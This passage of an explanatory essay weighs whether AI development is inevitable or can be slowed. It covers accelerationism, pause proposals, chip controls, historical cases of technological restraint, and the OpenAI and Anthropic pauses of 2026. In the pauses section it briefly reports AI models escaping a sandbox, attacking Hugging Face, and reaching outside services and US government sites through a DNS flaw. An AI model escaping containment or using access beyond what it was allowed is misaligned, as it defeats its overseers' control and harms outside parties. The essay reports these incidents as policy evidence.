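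In the Fridman interview, as in the March 2023 conversation, Verdon made acceleration sound fragile. OpenAI's board had briefly removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks earlier, and Verdon said that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology". He said he wanted "fault tolerant progress", and compared it to quantum error correction, which spreads information over many parts of a computer so that damage to a few parts does not destroy the information. He also worried that AI hardware depends on a few companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, and that anyone who captured one of them could capture the field.

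Fridman objected that both fast and slow progress can centralise power or spread it. A slowdown would concentrate control of AI if it licensed only three companies, but would spread control if it held the leaders in place while others caught up. Acceleration can also widen the gap that Verdon fears. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, a developer six months behind the leader has about 71% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, that developer has only 25%.

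It could get worse if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Verdon told Fridman that he expects "one big exponential" rather than a "hyperbolic singularity", in which growth approaches infinity at a finite date. The difference matters a lot for who ends up in control. On an exponential curve, a developer one year behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability, but on the simplest hyperbolic curve, the leader is 10% more capable than that developer ten years before the singularity, twice as capable one year before, and eleven times as capable about five weeks before.

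Buterin thinks something like this could happen, because the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead very quickly. He likes the idea of many competing AIs but doubts the arrangement would be stable. Ethereum has tried hard to avoid depending on any one piece of software, and the share of its network running the most popular program fell from over 70% to under 45%. Buterin stresses that this took coordinated effort. 80,000 Hours notes that *My techno-optimism* won praise from two camps that disagreed about AI. One reason may be that Buterin distrusts concentrated power as much as Verdon does.

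In nine small online polls, Buterin asked people whether they would rather see one group get a ten-year head start in advanced AI or see everyone delayed by ten years. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. The respondents were not a random sample, but their answers make sense only if AI can be delayed without creating a monopoly. Buterin wonders whether banning the most advanced research outright, with open-source rules for everything less advanced, might be more popular than licensing.

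Such a ban would still need an enforcer, and Verdon has a point there. Buterin concedes that unless a world government could catch every small group working on its own chips, somebody would eventually build superintelligent AI. He also fears that AI could let a few hundred people, or even five, control a whole country. He would rather speed up defensive technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure computers, an approach he calls d/acc. When he and Verdon debated in 2026, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summed up the choice as pushing progress as fast as possible or accelerating more carefully.

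### A convenient belief

Talk of inevitability can help the people who control AI, since nobody has to answer for something that was going to happen anyway. *The inevitability fetish*, a Substack essay, calls the claim to inevitability the "fundamental ideological core" of AI. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, sums up the Mechanize message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", and opens with a line attributed to Albert Camus about people who find a philosophy to excuse their lack of courage.

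The Mechanize essay invites this charge by ending, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." But a convenient belief can still be true, and a company's interest in automation is not evidence of whether a rival would have done the same work. That interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, especially when someone uses the argument to avoid a decision. An engineer who believes that somebody else would take the job may conclude that refusing it would achieve little, but the work could still be harmful.

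The claim about control also undermines the conclusion that resistance is pointless. Bell and Gray would have given the world much the same telephone, but Bell got the patent, and for years his company could sue competitors. Verdon thinks that one kind of control over AI leads to oppression and another to a future in which people run their own lives. If resistance changes who controls AI, it can determine which of these futures people get.

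## Whether AI development can be slowed

For years, few people tried to slow AI down, even among those who thought it might kill everyone. Most who feared this hoped to design a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found this odd, describing people who spent a decade and a half trying to design a "godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" but thought that asking others to wait was hopelessly ambitious.

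Grace argues that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although no law or protest stood in the way and bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Grace also suspects that people treat any pressure towards AI as infinitely strong, and so count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. An accelerationist who accepts the long-run reading of the inevitability thesis, that people can only delay the outcome, makes the same mistake by concluding that delay is pointless.

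Whether rivals have to race to build AI depends on how dangerous it is. In Grace's simplest model, a side loses 1 unit by building AI and takes 10 units from the other side if it builds alone. Building may also destroy everything, in which case both sides lose 10 units. If the chance of destruction is below 45%, each side should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each does best by doing what the other does, as in a stag hunt. Above 90%, neither gains by building.

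Grace made these numbers up, and the median machine learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance of human extinction at only 5–10%, which in this model leads to a race. In a more elaborate model, half of one side's safety work also protects the other side. Grace found a case in that model where the best strategy is to go as slowly as possible, even though unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is racing flat out.

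### Few companies and scarce chips

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. Over a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but none of the leading labs stopped. Jezos opposed slowing down, telling The New Atlantis that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death".

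PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands that year, wants a treaty banning the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe and the public has a say in how they are used. It wants a treaty because a company or country that stopped alone could lose out to one that carried on. Pause advocates therefore accept much of the competitive reading, on which competition prevents any single company or state from slowing down, but they think companies and states could slow down together.

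Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect any superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, including its makers, so they see no advantage in building it first. They want international monitors to watch every large collection of AI chips, and suggest that no one outside this system should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, and think states must be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by force.

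All these proposals depend on AI development being unusually easy to detect. Building a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, housed in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. The industry relies on Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could control the chip supply if they agreed to.

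This advantage may not last. Suppose that better methods halve the number of chips needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and a limit of 10,000 chips would no longer prevent it after a little over three. That explains both the very low limit and the ban on research. The ban is much harder to enforce than the limit because a new method can be sent in an email.

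### Technologies people gave up

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it would cause elsewhere. It leaves out useless technologies, which nobody needs a treaty to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill its developers too, so by this definition they would not count it as a temptation. Grace compares building it to eating sand, which the whole world also avoids without a treaty. The cases are still relevant because many AI developers expect to survive and get rich.

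In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that still banned the most dangerous experiments. The scientists who paused gave up a head start and perhaps some prizes, but there was almost no industry to lobby against the moratorium. Genentech, which first made human insulin with the technique, was founded in 1976.

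Human cloning is a longer-running example of restraint. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997, and researchers in China cloned monkeys two decades later. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person in the nearly thirty years since Dolly. The United Nations has adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning, and Grace takes this restraint as evidence that countries can converge on caution without a formal agreement. But the incentive to clone people was much weaker than the incentive to develop AI. Few people want a clone, and Barnett and colleagues point out that the benefits would take too long to arrive.

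Vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that can cause fatal heart disease, offered a much larger benefit. Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other countries were free to go ahead, but none had a vaccine ready when the ban ended. Most of the deaths were in poor countries, so the commercial incentive was far weaker than it is for AI. The ban is good evidence that regulators can hold back something valuable for decades, though the deaths in that time are a strong argument against letting them.

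All three cases count against the strict reading, that no human choice can change the pace of technology, but none involved a military race between great powers. The closest example of such a race is biological weapons, where restraint partly failed. The United States renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and ran for about two decades. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths the authorities blamed on bad meat.

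The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. An AI treaty would face the same suspicion, with more money and military power at stake. Data centres are easier to spot than laboratories, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. Checking compliance would require either inspections inside data centres or chips that report how they are being used.

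### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies stopped some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it had paused because its AI agents had attacked the startup Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

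OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in the system that looks up web addresses. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that, during the pause, OpenAI told the Associated Press it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

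These pauses are more evidence against the strict reading. They also count against a crude version of the competitive reading, since a company stopped while its rivals did not and still seems to be competitive. But an accelerationist can fairly point out that the second pause lasted only eleven days, which a developer might lose to a broken cooling system. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would also have wanted earlier notice of the restart. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

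Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers "pacing" to pausing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

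Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

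Pause advocates were unimpressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research carried on. Lifland gives these median estimates, all of them very uncertain, for the waiting periods:

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
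|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Amodei wants the law to require 60–90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, and writes, "You need to stop the car!"

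Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei hopes that a year or two would do a lot of good, while Lifland thinks it will take many years. By Amodei's figures, US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long slowdown would have to include China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland would therefore accept that competition rules out a pause only after a serious attempt at a deal had failed.

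### Agreeing on a limit

On the day Amodei's sequel came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They argue that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground, so the same rules should bind its competitors. Their proposal accepts the competitive reading and tries to change the incentives behind it.

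The labs would need a way to measure compliance with the limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the right next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, which would be necessary because perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning.

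Two fierce rivals were asking for common rules, but Amodei wanted a law with waiting periods and OpenAI wanted agreed limits on capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets supporters promise almost anything. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the labs may be sincere but points out that a slower pace would suit them strategically, which anyone who shares Verdon's fear of an AI cartel will readily believe.

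### Chips, China and growth

Governments have done more to restrict chips than to restrict AI models. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Amodei wants to keep strict export controls while the two countries work together on AI safety.

If the chip controls hold back Chinese labs, that would support the pause advocates' claim that whoever controls the chips can slow AI development. But the controls are meant to slow China for the benefit of the United States. After agreeing with Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and meant to stay ahead, so it would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. An accelerationist could take this as confirmation that competition between the two countries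 prevents a general slowdown.

The same controls could also give the United States more room to slow down, since a rival that is further behind takes longer to catch up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. But the United States may not use its lead that way, since a country that has worked hard for a lead tends to find reasons to extend it.

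An accelerationist can add that AI would keep growing even under much tighter controls. If controls cut the growth of the world's AI computing power from fourfold a year to twofold, the growth rate k in the simple model of Land's feedback loop would halve, from about 1.4 a year to 0.7. Computing power would still grow a thousandfold, but in ten years instead of five. That is compatible with the long-run reading, but five extra years is far more than the one or two that Amodei hopes for.

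For now, progress seems to be speeding up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. It concludes that the company's progress is already at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI did much of the research. If so, a few short pauses won't return progress to its earlier pace. But the speedup comes from labs using their new models for research, which a waiting period would restrict.

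Some accelerationists may come to want a slower pace for their own reasons. Venkatesh Rao makes that case in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (September 2026). His motto, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about not rushing under pressure. Recombinant DNA is a good example. Scientists paused their work for some months, agreed on rules, and had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. In nuclear power, by contrast, American utilities were already cutting their orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they started no new reactors for about three decades after it.

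A bad enough AI accident could do the same to AI, so even someone who cares only about speed has a reason to accept short pauses. This argument won't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't expect anyone to survive such an accident. It also doesn't justify stopping for decades, because a long enough pause would delay AI more than the accident it was meant to prevent.
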